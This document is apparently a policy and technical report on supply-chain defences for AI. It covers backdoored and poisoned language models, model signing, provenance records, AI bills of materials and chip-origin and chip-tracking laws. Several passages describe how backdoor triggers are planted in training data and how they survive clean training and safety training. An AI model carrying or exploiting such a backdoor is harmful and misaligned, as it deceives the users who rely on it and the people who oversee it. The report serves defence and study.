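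Poisoned pretraining data is much harder to remedy. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a model halfway through training had already seen about half the poisoned documents, so reverting to a version early enough to avoid them would also discard much of the useful training. Retraining from clean data should work, but the developer must first find the poison and then pay for most or all of the training again. A company that only downloaded the model cannot do this. Data provenance records could narrow the search by showing where each part of the data came from.

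Further training on clean data is cheaper, but its effect is uncertain. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the file-path backdoor scored 92.0 per cent after the first stage of clean post-training and 92.7 per cent after the last. Microsoft cites Anthropic research in which several kinds of safety training also failed to remove backdoors. But the language-switching backdoor in the 2025 study slowly weakened with further training on clean text, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

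Other methods change the model's internal workings. Researchers have tried removing the neurons that a backdoor depends on, and *LLM Forensics* reports that switching off certain features suppressed the triggered behaviour. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes planting a known backdoor and using the mechanisms it shares with unknown ones to remove both. An owner who doesn't know the real trigger cannot easily check whether any of these methods has worked, because without the trigger the model behaved normally before treatment too.

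Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to control what a deployed agent can do. Isolation and a short list of permitted commands would block a command to download and run an unknown program, whatever the trigger. These measures also help against harmful templates, but they would not stop a model from giving a customer false advice or writing insecure code, so the bank would also have to review the work of any model it later found to have a backdoor.

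## Signatures, provenance records and bills of materials

A developer who finds poisoned data has to work out which models were trained on it, and customers need to know whether they are running one of those models. Digital signatures, provenance records and bills of materials can help. Provenance records describe how a set of files was made, and bills of materials list what the files contain.

Suppose a supplier makes a customer-service model for the bank. The supplier downloads an open model, trains it further on 20,000 sample conversations and delivers the result. Before the supplier computes the dataset's hash, a labeller hides a trigger in 250 of the conversations.

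| Record | Question it answers | What it correctly states | Why it misses the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who approved these bytes? | The supplier released exactly these files | The supplier didn't know about the trigger |
| Provenance record | How did someone make them? | The supplier trained this open model on this dataset with this program | The poison was already in the dataset |
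| Bill of materials | What is inside? | The open model, the dataset and the software packages, with versions | It names the dataset but doesn't examine each conversation |

In this example, the signature, provenance record and bill of materials are all correct, but the model still has a backdoor. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), also proposes signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. A claim of a good score would also be true here, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. The paper adds that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when a model fails. This is hard to accept, because the signature in this example proves that the supplier released the poisoned files.

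### Signing a model made of many files

A model usually comes as a folder of weights, settings and other files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format for signing the whole folder at once, published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It works with several kinds of key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends using Sigstore, a free signing service, in roughly this way:

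1. The supplier's signing program computes a hash of every file in the folder, including the chat template.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest, using a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same list.
3. The supplier logs in with an ordinary account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that account and expires soon afterwards.
4. The program signs the manifest with the key.
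5. It enters the signature and certificate in a public log and saves them in a separate file beside the model.
6. Before loading the model, the bank's program checks the signature, the log entry and the signer's identity. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The signature protects only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that developers often sign only the weights and treat templates and settings as files that anyone may adjust later. Signing and checking the complete folder blocks the attack in that paper. The bank's program should also reject any file not listed in the manifest, because adding a Python file would not change any of the listed files' hashes.

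Checking the signer's identity matters as much as checking the hashes. Anyone can get a Sigstore certificate for their own account, so whoever uploaded the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have given it a valid signature. Only users who knew which account should have signed it would have noticed that the signature came from the wrong one.

The public log stores its entries in a tree of hashes. Proving that an entry is in a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* hashes, or 30 for a billion entries. If a rogue insider releases a model in the company's name, the log makes the release visible, though Sigstore argues that it prevents such releases. Someone at the company still has to watch the log for signatures that nobody there recognises.

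### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. It also signs agent skills in the same format, according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*. Google has also tried automatic signing with Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account. Developers do no extra work, but the signature cannot reveal a change made before the upload.

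Hugging Face lets users sign the changes they make to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21 per cent). *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the site's own report that a signature was valid, which would be little help if an intruder controlled the site. Both studies predate the OpenSSF format, and signing may be more common now.

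The available tools suggest that few users check model signatures, though there seem to be no published figures. NVIDIA's NIM software automatically checks the hashes of downloaded files, but users have to install a separate tool to check the signature, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, describes a similar gap in KServe, a widely used program for running models on groups of servers. The servers' security rules are applied to a job before it downloads the model, so they don't cover the model's files.

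Kliukovkin proposes checking a model's files as they download. In his tests, hashing during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 per cent. On a 40-minute download, those increases are about two seconds and 21 minutes. Speed is therefore a weak reason to skip the check. KServe's developers had not yet adopted the proposal when the paper appeared.

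### Signed originals and compressed copies

People who run compressed GGUF models often use a copy made by someone other than the developer. The developer's signature covers the original weights and doesn't match the copy. Whoever compressed the model can sign the new file, but they could sign a copy with a backdoor just as easily. To confirm that the copy came from the original weights, somebody has to repeat the compression and get the same file.

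*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) looked for the information needed to do this in 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded all of it. The original weights and other main inputs were available for 148, but none recorded the full software environment, and the GGUF format has no field for it.

The researchers then tried to recreate files from four repositories that disclosed an unusual amount of information. Using only that information, they reproduced none of the files in the most common compressed format. After working out two settings that the publishers had not documented, they exactly reproduced seven of the eight target files on one type of processor and five on another. Liu and Tsai also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

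A comparison that accepts small differences between the files is less safe. The study's statistical tests did not detect a targeted change to the part of the model that represents words, so Liu and Tsai recommend accepting only an exact match. Even an exact match proves only that the compression was honest, and the copy may still have any backdoor that was in the original.

### Recording how software was built

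Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which began as Google's internal rules, is a set of requirements for provenance records. Its *Build* page defines four levels.

| Level | What the producer needs | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, since the record is easy to forge |
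| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changes after the build |
| 3 | A hardened service that keeps builds apart and hides the signing key from them | Changes during the build |

These levels would not have stopped the October release of LiteLLM, because the project's genuine pipeline built it. SLSA version 1.2 adds a separate set of levels for how a project manages changes to its source code.

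SLSA records commonly use in-toto, a general format for signed statements about files. Each statement gives a file's hash and a claim about the file, such as which inputs went into it. A series of statements can link every step of a process. If the output hash in the record for cleaning a dataset differs from the input hash in the training record, someone changed the data in between or used the wrong file. OpenSSF's model signatures also store their manifests as in-toto statements.

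### When the build is a training run

A buyer who doubts a provenance record for ordinary software can sometimes check it by rebuilding the program. Liu and Tsai note that more than 96 per cent of the packages in one version of Debian, a popular operating system, come out identical in repeated test builds. A training run that takes months is too expensive to repeat as a check, and a second run would produce different weights, so the buyer has to trust whoever recorded the first run.

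That record is also harder to make. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, describe Google's own experience. Training often consists of improvised steps on several systems, and engineers can add data or code while it is running. The special processors involved make it difficult to seal the run off from everything else, as SLSA's highest level expects. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare three ways to record what went into a model:

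- The programs that load data and save models can write down each file they use. Engineers may have other ways of reading files, which these programs miss.
- The storage system's logs can show every file that was opened, but it is hard to tell which model each access belonged to.
- A sealed environment can block any input that isn't on a declared list. This gives the best record, but every team has to use it.

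In April 2024, Google was exploring the second method. It was also starting to sign records that link each model to the account that trained it, so that an employee could not secretly replace the weights. This work extends an older system that prevents any one person from putting unreviewed code into Google's live services. Google's description, the source for this paragraph, does not include the number of its models that have such records.

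Long training runs also need protection while they are in progress. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model, to restart from after a crash. An attacker who altered a checkpoint would affect all the training that followed. The training program can sign each checkpoint and verify it before restarting, but Google's signing library left this off by default because hashing such large files causes delays. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing on the graphics processor and arranging the hashes in a tree, so that only the changed parts need hashing again. The tree should help most when later training changes only a few layers, and less in a full training run, where nearly all the weights change between checkpoints.

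*Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025), a later article from Google, still describes version control for datasets as less mature than for code. It also repeats the 2024 paper's argument that developers will not use security tools that are too much trouble.

### Provenance for training data

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording each data source with its version, web address or seller, hashes, token count, and any cleaning or filtering. Developers should also protect the record of how they mixed the sources, because an insider could change the mix without editing any documents.

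A record can name only the dataset or cover every document in it. Chaudhuri and colleagues leave this choice open. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for a billion documents take up 32 gigabytes, which is small compared with the dataset. If the developer arranges the hashes in a tree like Sigstore's log, 30 of them, or 960 bytes, are enough to prove that a particular document was included. An investigator who found a poisoned page could then check whether a model had trained on that exact page. The investigator would also need to search for near-duplicates, which have different hashes.

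Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend that developers who clean a dataset give the cleaned version its own record, with a link to the original. *Sentry* (2025) authenticates both datasets and models, and C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends a system for labelling the origin of media files to training data. These methods can reveal changes made after someone hashed the data, but not poison that a crawler had already collected.

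### Bills of materials for AI

CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, now also cover AI. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. An earlier version of SPDX is an international standard.

| | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component with an attached model card, which describes its design, tests and limits | A package with a special set of AI fields |
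| Training data | A data component, or an entry in the model card | A dataset package with its own fields, linked to the model as "trained on" |
| Devices and firmware | Separate component types | Labels that give a component's purpose |

SPDX's explicit link makes it easy to find every model trained on one dataset. CycloneDX can also carry information about known flaws in the listed parts, which suits security teams. Either format can hold a detailed list or an almost empty one, so buyers need to specify what they want the list to include.

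In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. Its seven clusters cover the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the supplier should give its producer, version, hash, training and lineage (the models it came from). The hash may cover the weights, the model file or other related files, so a supplier could follow the guidance without including the chat template in the hash.

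Requirements for general software lists have become stricter too. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from several other countries, adds a hash for each component and a signature by the list's author. The author should also say whether the list was made before, during or after the build, because a list made from source code can miss something added later. The author must mark missing information as unknown, so that readers don't take a blank field to mean that a component has no parts.

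Chaudhuri and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI does not need its own bill of materials because SLSA provenance and a model card together contain the same information, though they said their view might change. GCSCC, the Oxford centre behind the supply-chain scheme in the first section, has interviewed nine experts from projects working on AI bills of materials. Its *What is Material to the AI Bill of Materials?* (2026) gives preliminary findings but does not recommend a set of fields. It calls AI bills of materials necessary but not sufficient, and says the main problems are checking the integrity of every component and the lack of a good worldwide database of AI vulnerabilities.

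The lack of a database of poisoned models and datasets is a serious problem. A company can check its software list against public databases and learn within minutes that a package has a known flaw, but its list of models and datasets can help only after a warning arrives some other way.

### How complete are real records?

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1,922,385 Hugging Face models. Only 29.6 per cent named a base model and 7.1 per cent named any training dataset. The first figure understates how many developers disclosed what they could, because models trained from scratch have no base model to name. The second figure does not have this problem, because every model has training data. Liu and Tsai found that 19 of their 198 repositories stated which release of the compression software the publisher had used.

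These studies measured how often developers filled in a field, but the entries can be wrong. Measuring accuracy would require models with known contents. Researchers could build some from selected packages and data, use several tools to list their contents, and count the missing and invented entries.

### Hardware and firmware lists

A hardware bill of materials lists the chips and other parts on a board, ideally with their makers and part numbers. An inspector can compare this list with the board itself. The list should describe the individual server, since a list for the whole product line would not show which substitute parts a buyer received. CISA's document refers to guidelines from India's CERT-In, which cover hardware and AI as well as software.

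A firmware list gives the version and hash of the code in each device. The bank can use these hashes as reference values when a server attests to its state. The list should cover every device with its own firmware, not just the main board. Neither a hardware list nor a firmware list can reveal a Trojan inside a genuine chip.

### Stolen keys, unread lists and trade secrets

Critics point out that an attacker with a stolen signing key can make malware look genuine. Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce this risk because there is no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the supplier's account or build system can still request a new certificate. CoSAI replies that the attacker would then have to compromise several parties to hide the attack, which is only partly convincing. The log preserves evidence of the false signature, but a bank that checks only for a valid signature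 from the right account will load the model before anyone finds that evidence. For important models, the bank could require a second signature from a separate team that has tested the files.

Bills of materials can be useful even if, as some critics complain, nobody reads them. A program can compare each new one with the company's rules and block any model that is unsigned or has an unknown base model. Such rules do little unless the company enforces them. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* found that requiring signatures increased their number and that good tools improved their quality. The same is probably true of bills of materials, although that study did not examine them.

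Suppliers may also refuse to disclose their training data because it is a trade secret or because they fear copyright claims. Such a supplier can keep the full record private and publish only the top hash of its hash tree. It could later prove to an auditor that a given document was in the dataset, but could not change the record without detection. This is a reasonable compromise for large developers, but customers cannot search the private record and would depend on the supplier to answer quickly after an incident. The contract should therefore set a deadline for those answers.

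### Finding affected systems and withdrawing trust

Suppose an investigator discovers the 250 poisoned conversations. The bank searches its records for the dataset's hash and finds the customer-service model. It then searches for that model's hash and finds two later versions and a compressed copy, along with the six servers that run them. Without the records, staff would have to ask every team what it had downloaded and trained. The search has to go through several layers of dependencies. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that Log4j, a package with a severe flaw discovered in 2021, was sometimes twelve layers down in other software.

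When one step in a model's ancestry is unrecorded, a search can miss every ancestor before it. If three steps separate a model from a poisoned ancestor, and each has an independent 29.6 per cent chance of being recorded, a search will find the whole chain only about 2.6 per cent of the time (0.296³). A company can trace its own models much more reliably by refusing to store any without a complete record.

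Provenance records also help when an attacker has compromised a training system but investigators don't yet know which files were poisoned. Google's paper suggests using the records to find every model trained on that system, so that developers can examine those models and retrain them if necessary. If investigators know when the attacker got in, they can use dates to narrow the search.

Withdrawing trust from a signer works in a similar way. If an attacker took over the supplier's account on 3 March and the supplier noticed on 20 March, the bank can use the log's dates to reject signatures made from 3 March onwards and keep using models signed earlier. The log's entries also show the supplier which files to review. With an old-fashioned key and no trustworthy dates, an attacker could backdate a signature, so the bank would have to reject everything signed with that key until the supplier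 had checked the files and signed them again.

Changing the rule does not stop a model that is already running. Kliukovkin notes that KServe's download step doesn't run again when only the model server restarts, so a check in that step wouldn't either. Operators therefore have to find the running copies, shut them down and delete the stored files before starting a trusted version.

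## Standards and purchasing rules

The bank can demand records and prompt answers from its suppliers only if a contract or a law gives it that right. Many documents describe how suppliers should guard against tampering, but not all of them are binding. A technical specification defines how something must work. SPDM, for example, defines how server components exchange messages. A management standard describes how an organisation should run its processes, and a certificate is an assessor's statement that a product or company met a standard. A government can enforce a legal duty, and a voluntary standard can become binding if a customer writes it into a contract.

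| Rule | What kind it is | Who checks | Would it reveal a tampered part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-161 | Management standard | The organisation and its auditors | Only if the organisation inspects parts well |
| ISO/IEC 20243 | Management standard with a certificate | The company or an outside assessor | No, it assesses the company's processes |
| SEMI E187 and E188 | Technical specifications for factory machines | The machine's supplier and buyer | Malware on a machine, but not a changed chip |
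| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Legal duty | Usually the maker | Sometimes, through the product's own integrity checks |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Legal duty for high-risk systems | Usually the developer | Perhaps, but it names no test |
| Section 5949 (US) | Purchasing ban from December 2027 | The seller, who signs a certificate | No, it concerns only who made the chip |
| Section 1513 (US) | Instruction to the Pentagon | Depends on later contract rules | Depends on those rules |
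| Chip Security Act (US) | Bill | The Commerce Department and exporters | A moved chip, or a disabled location check |

### Standards for suppliers and factories

NIST's SP 800-161, a guide to managing supply-chain risk, includes measures for recording where parts came from, inspecting them, checking that they are genuine and protecting systems against tampering. US agencies have to follow NIST's guidelines, while companies do so by choice or because a contract requires it. NIST's baseline includes the tamper-protection measure only for systems whose failure would do severe harm. The guide also lets each organisation choose how to inspect parts, so one agency might X-ray a board while another might only look at the seals on the box.

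The evidence on adoption is old but discouraging. In December 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for the US Congress, reported that none of the 23 civilian agencies it reviewed had fully put in place all seven of the basic supply-chain practices it looked for, and 14 had put in place none. NIST published the current version of the guide after that report, in 2022.

ISO/IEC 20243 covers counterfeits and "maliciously tainted" products, meaning genuine products that someone has altered. A company can assess itself or pay an outside assessor, who reviews evidence that the company follows the required processes but does not open any chips. A certified company could therefore ship a processor with swapped logic cells if one of its engineers had changed the layout file and nobody noticed.

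The two SEMI standards deal with infected equipment like the machine that stopped TSMC's factories in 2018. E187, which TSMC helped to write, sets security requirements for the computers inside new factory equipment, such as supported operating systems, network protection and activity logs. E188 calls for suppliers to make sure equipment is free of malware when they deliver or service it. Both standards should make it harder to break into a factory, but they would not stop an employee with a valid login from replacing a layout file, because the new file would not be malware. NIST's draft profile for semiconductor manufacturing (2025) applies the institute's general security framework to chip makers and their equipment suppliers. It is voluntary and offers no certification.

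### European duties

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the European Union. Makers must protect a product's programs and settings against unauthorised changes, take care when they add other companies' components, and keep a software bill of materials that lists at least the direct dependencies. They do not have to publish it. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

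Makers can assess most products themselves. The act sets stricter procedures for certain categories, including network interfaces, boot managers and microprocessors with security functions, and requires an outside assessment for tamper-resistant processors. It does not name graphics processors. A maker could argue that its accelerator is an ordinary product, but a regulator could count the accelerator's attestation hardware as a security function.

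Model files fit the act even less well. It defines software as computer code, but weights are numbers, so it is unclear whether a file of weights sold separately counts as software. The act also mostly exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which probably excludes many of the models on Hugging Face.

Article 15 of the AI Act calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components in high-risk systems. A program that decides who gets a loan is high-risk, but a bank's customer-service model normally is not. The article does not specify which tests are good enough. EN 304 223, a voluntary standard from the European standards body ETSI, includes a provision for developers to publish hashes of the model components they share.

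European banks must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It requires them to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to secure audit rights in contracts for critical functions. These rights would help the bank question its cloud company, but several contracts separate the bank from the foundry that made the processors.

### What US agencies may buy

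Section 1513 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover counterfeit parts, data poisoning, adversarial tampering, insider threats and theft. Congress asked for a progress report by 16 June 2026. The section is unusual because it puts hardware and models under one set of rules. Suppliers have no new duty until the Pentagon writes the framework into its contracts. The section does not specify whether a supplier would have to test a model for backdoors or only describe how it tries to prevent them.

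Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023 bans chips according to who made them. From 23 December 2027, US agencies may not buy electronics containing chips from the Chinese companies SMIC (a foundry), CXMT (which makes working memory) and YMTC (which makes flash memory), or from their affiliates. The government can add other companies with ties to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It had added none by February 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington.

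On 17 February, the FAR Council (2026), which writes the US government's purchasing rules, proposed a rule to apply the ban. It argues that attackers have many chances to add backdoors or malicious firmware while a chip is being made, and that these become far harder to find once the chip is inside a product. The public could comment until 20 April. The council does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December, but Congress set the ban's starting date in the law.

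The ban has two parts:

- Agencies may not buy a product or service that contains one of the banned chips. This applies to all agencies and most electronics.
- For critical systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command, agencies also may not buy a product that uses other electronics containing such chips. The council's example is a ground station that contains none of the chips but controls a drone that does.

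The rule has no minimum price, so it would cover a power adapter as well as a server. It would also cover commercial computing and telecommunications services, but not other commercial services such as hotel rooms. An AI server is more likely to break the rule because of a minor part, such as a drive with YMTC memory or a small control chip from SMIC, than because of its graphics processors. TSMC and Samsung make NVIDIA's graphics processors.

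### What counts as a reasonable inquiry

A seller would have to certify that it had made a "reasonable inquiry" into where its chips came from. It could use its own records, the websites of suppliers and manufacturers, and a list that the Commerce Department plans to publish. If these did not show the chips' origin, the seller would have to ask its suppliers to make the same inquiry and certify the result. It could then rely on their certifications unless it had reason to doubt them.

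Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* (2026), an alert from another law firm, notes that the rule requires neither an outside audit nor documents that prove compliance. Sellers would not have to submit a bill of materials either. This limits the burden on sellers, but a certificate is only as reliable as the paperwork behind it. A broker who relabelled a banned memory chip and forged its papers would deceive an honest seller into signing a false certificate.

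A contractor who later found or suspected a banned chip would have 72 hours to report it. The law allows up to 60 days for critical systems, but the council chose the shorter limit to match similar rules. Contractors who report on time would not face civil liability for chips in products they did not make. For products they made themselves, they would also have to show a thorough effort to find and remove the chips. This protection is sensible because suppliers who expect punishment have a reason not to look for banned chips.

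Agencies could keep the equipment they already own and continue to buy spare parts for it, so a server bought in 2026 could contain a banned chip for the rest of its working life. Commercial products with no alternative would be exempt until 23 December 2028. Crowell & Moring say that only the government can invoke this exemption, while Inside Government Contracts finds the rule unclear about who decides. An agency head could also grant a renewable waiver of up to two years after finding that no affordable alternative exists and that the purchase would not endanger national security.

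The council estimates the total cost at about $1.86 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year. The bank could benefit even though it does not sell to the government, because certain contractors would also have to tell their private customers about banned chips.

### Is origin a good guide to risk?

The case for banning chips by origin is that identifying a chip's maker is much cheaper than inspecting the chip. A buyer can avoid the risk from a company controlled by a hostile government without proving that any particular chip is malicious.

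The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, makes this case in its comments to the FAR Council. It says all three companies have received state support and supply organisations connected to the Chinese military, and that Beijing can compel companies to help its intelligence services. It also argues that federal purchases give these companies money and market share. It cites a forecast that Chinese firms will make nearly 40 per cent of the world's foundational chips, the older and simpler kinds, within a decade. If the United States depended on these chips, China could pressure it by cutting off supplies.

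The ban can deny revenue to the Chinese military's suppliers, or avoid dependence on them, even if nobody has ever altered a chip. The evidence for tampering is weaker. The foundation gives no example of a malicious circuit in a chip from any of the three companies. It also says that the FAR Council's proposal cites a warning from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center about hidden weaknesses in chips made by foreign adversaries. But the proposal cites the centre for a narrower claim, that semiconductors are among the sectors where disruption could do the most harm. The passage about backdoors is the council's own, and it refers to "adversaries and other threat actors" in general.

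The main objection to a ban by origin is that it does not detect tampering. The ban would allow an altered chip from an approved foundry, or a genuine chip with malicious firmware. The attackers behind SolarWinds and LiteLLM got in through software, so an agency with no Chinese chips would have been just as exposed. An engineer in an allied country could also take a bribe. A state that knows its own foundries are banned has more reason to use these other routes.

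Origin rules are still worth having, even though they miss other routes for tampering. A foundry has more power to alter a chip than almost anyone else in the supply chain, and a government that can give it secret orders doesn't need to recruit an insider. Origin is a reasonable guide to the risk of tampering by the foundry, especially in weapons and intelligence systems. But it doesn't establish that a finished AI server is safe, and an agency that treated the origin certificate as proof of integrity could end up inspecting less than before.

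Congress may extend the approach to certain Chinese chips made on silicon carbide, a material used in power electronics. Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the defence bill the House passed in July included a ban on Pentagon purchases of these chips.

### Location checks built into chips

The Chip Security Act raises a harder problem because it would require chipmakers to add a control function to their own products. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking restricted AI chips to China (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls has few resources and has to track chips through many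 countries and companies.

A location check that the maker approved would not count as tampering. The US government would regard it as a safeguard, but a foreign customer might regard it as a hidden control.

The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version of the bill, would let the Commerce Department require inspections at the customer's site, signed statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or location checks by ping. The department would have 210 days after the law passed to report to Congress on suitable methods and a year to issue a final rule.

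A ping check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server whose location is known. The server sends a challenge, as in attestation, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the round trip takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no further away than

d = vt / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and receives the answer 4 milliseconds later, the chip is within 400 kilometres, because the signal has to travel both ways. An answer from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but nothing can make the signal arrive early. The method therefore shows roughly which region a chip is in, but not which building.

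The check depends on the chip's secret key. A smuggler who extracted the key could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in China. TEE.fail extracted such keys from server processors, but not from an NVIDIA graphics processor. The smuggler would need a separate key for every chip, which would make smuggling thousands much more expensive.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's CSET in September 2026, concludes that the best method of tracking chips would be ping checks, followed by physical inspections where results are suspicious. These would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But CSET finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have had too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods first, and having an independent organisation run the servers so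 that chip makers do not check themselves.

Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill describes inspections as "periodic" but does not require them to be random. This is a weakness because a customer who knows the date can bring in borrowed chips or move out incriminating equipment.

None of these methods checks for a Trojan or altered firmware. The June amendment would let the Commerce Department require reports of tampering, but only of attempts to disable or deceive the security mechanism. A server with a malicious BMC would pass as long as it stayed at its authorized location.

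### Would such controls create a weakness?

NVIDIA objected in an August 2025 blog post, arguing that backdoors and kill switches, which turn a chip off remotely, would create weaknesses that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. It compared such proposals to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in access for law enforcement. Researchers soon found flaws in that device.

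The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety group that supports the bill, replies that a location check does not decrypt anything, whereas the Clipper Chip let officials read private messages. It also says that companies would hold the location data and would inform the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That claim fits poorly with the June amendment, which would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip and to demand the information it needs from companies.

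The amendment also says that it does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area) or physical changes to the hardware. It does not expressly ban these features, however. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, wants to go further, and told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he now intends to propose licences that a chip would have to verify before it could connect.

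NVIDIA's objection is strong against a kill switch but weaker against a location check. An attacker who took over a kill switch could shut down every AI service that relied on the affected chips, whereas one who took over a location check could probably find out where the chips are or send false reports, which is much less damaging. The functions a location check needs also exist already, since these processors have a secret key and can sign a challenge for attestation. But every extra function that accepts outside messages needs secure code and regular updates. Because of this risk, the amendment requires the Commerce Department to study whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new flaws.

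The industry has also questioned whether the checks would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Foster says that NVIDIA's representatives privately told him they could make the checks work. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account. NVIDIA already sells a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could show customers which country their chips are in. This makes it hard to believe that location checks are impossible, though the tool is for cooperative customers and does not have to work against smugglers.

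Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* quotes an NBC News report that six firms specialising in tracking sensitive shipments support the bill. These firms have relevant expertise, but they might also profit from selling the required services.

Shao (2026), in a New York University law journal, considers the bill well-intentioned but poorly drafted, arguing that its ambiguous wording and lack of enforcement mechanisms could harm American chip makers without achieving its security aims. The June amendment addresses part of this criticism by treating violations as breaches of export law, but still leaves most technical choices to the Commerce Department. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, asks whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology.

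China had already raised that question on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator referred to American calls for tracking features but published no technical evidence that the H20 contained one, and NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. The accusation is weak evidence about the H20, because China has commercial and political reasons to discourage the use of American chips, but it shows how a proposed feature can damage trust before anyone builds it.

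Makers could reduce this distrust by publishing the code and specifying exactly what information a chip sends. An outside laboratory could then confirm that the code has no command to stop the chip. Some buyers would still worry about the silicon itself.

### Where the bills stand

The Chip Security Act is one of three bills on chip exports in the annual US defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to sell less chipmaking equipment to China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include all three.

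A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, say that it runs to more than 4,000 pages, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and could come to a vote in the House that week. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Congress was on course to pass the measures within days. The measures were not yet law on 8 December, and the final wording may differ from the June amendment. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that in July China condemned the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill.

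### Overlaps, conflicts and gaps

Several of these rules require the same evidence. A server maker that keeps good records of its parts can use them for SP 800-161, ISO/IEC 20243 and a Section 5949 certificate. In the EU, a high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's main security requirements also counts as meeting the security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Reporting deadlines still differ, so a company that sells in the EU and the US needs separate procedures. It might have 24 hours to warn European authorities of an exploited flaw and 72 hours to tell a US agency about a banned chip.

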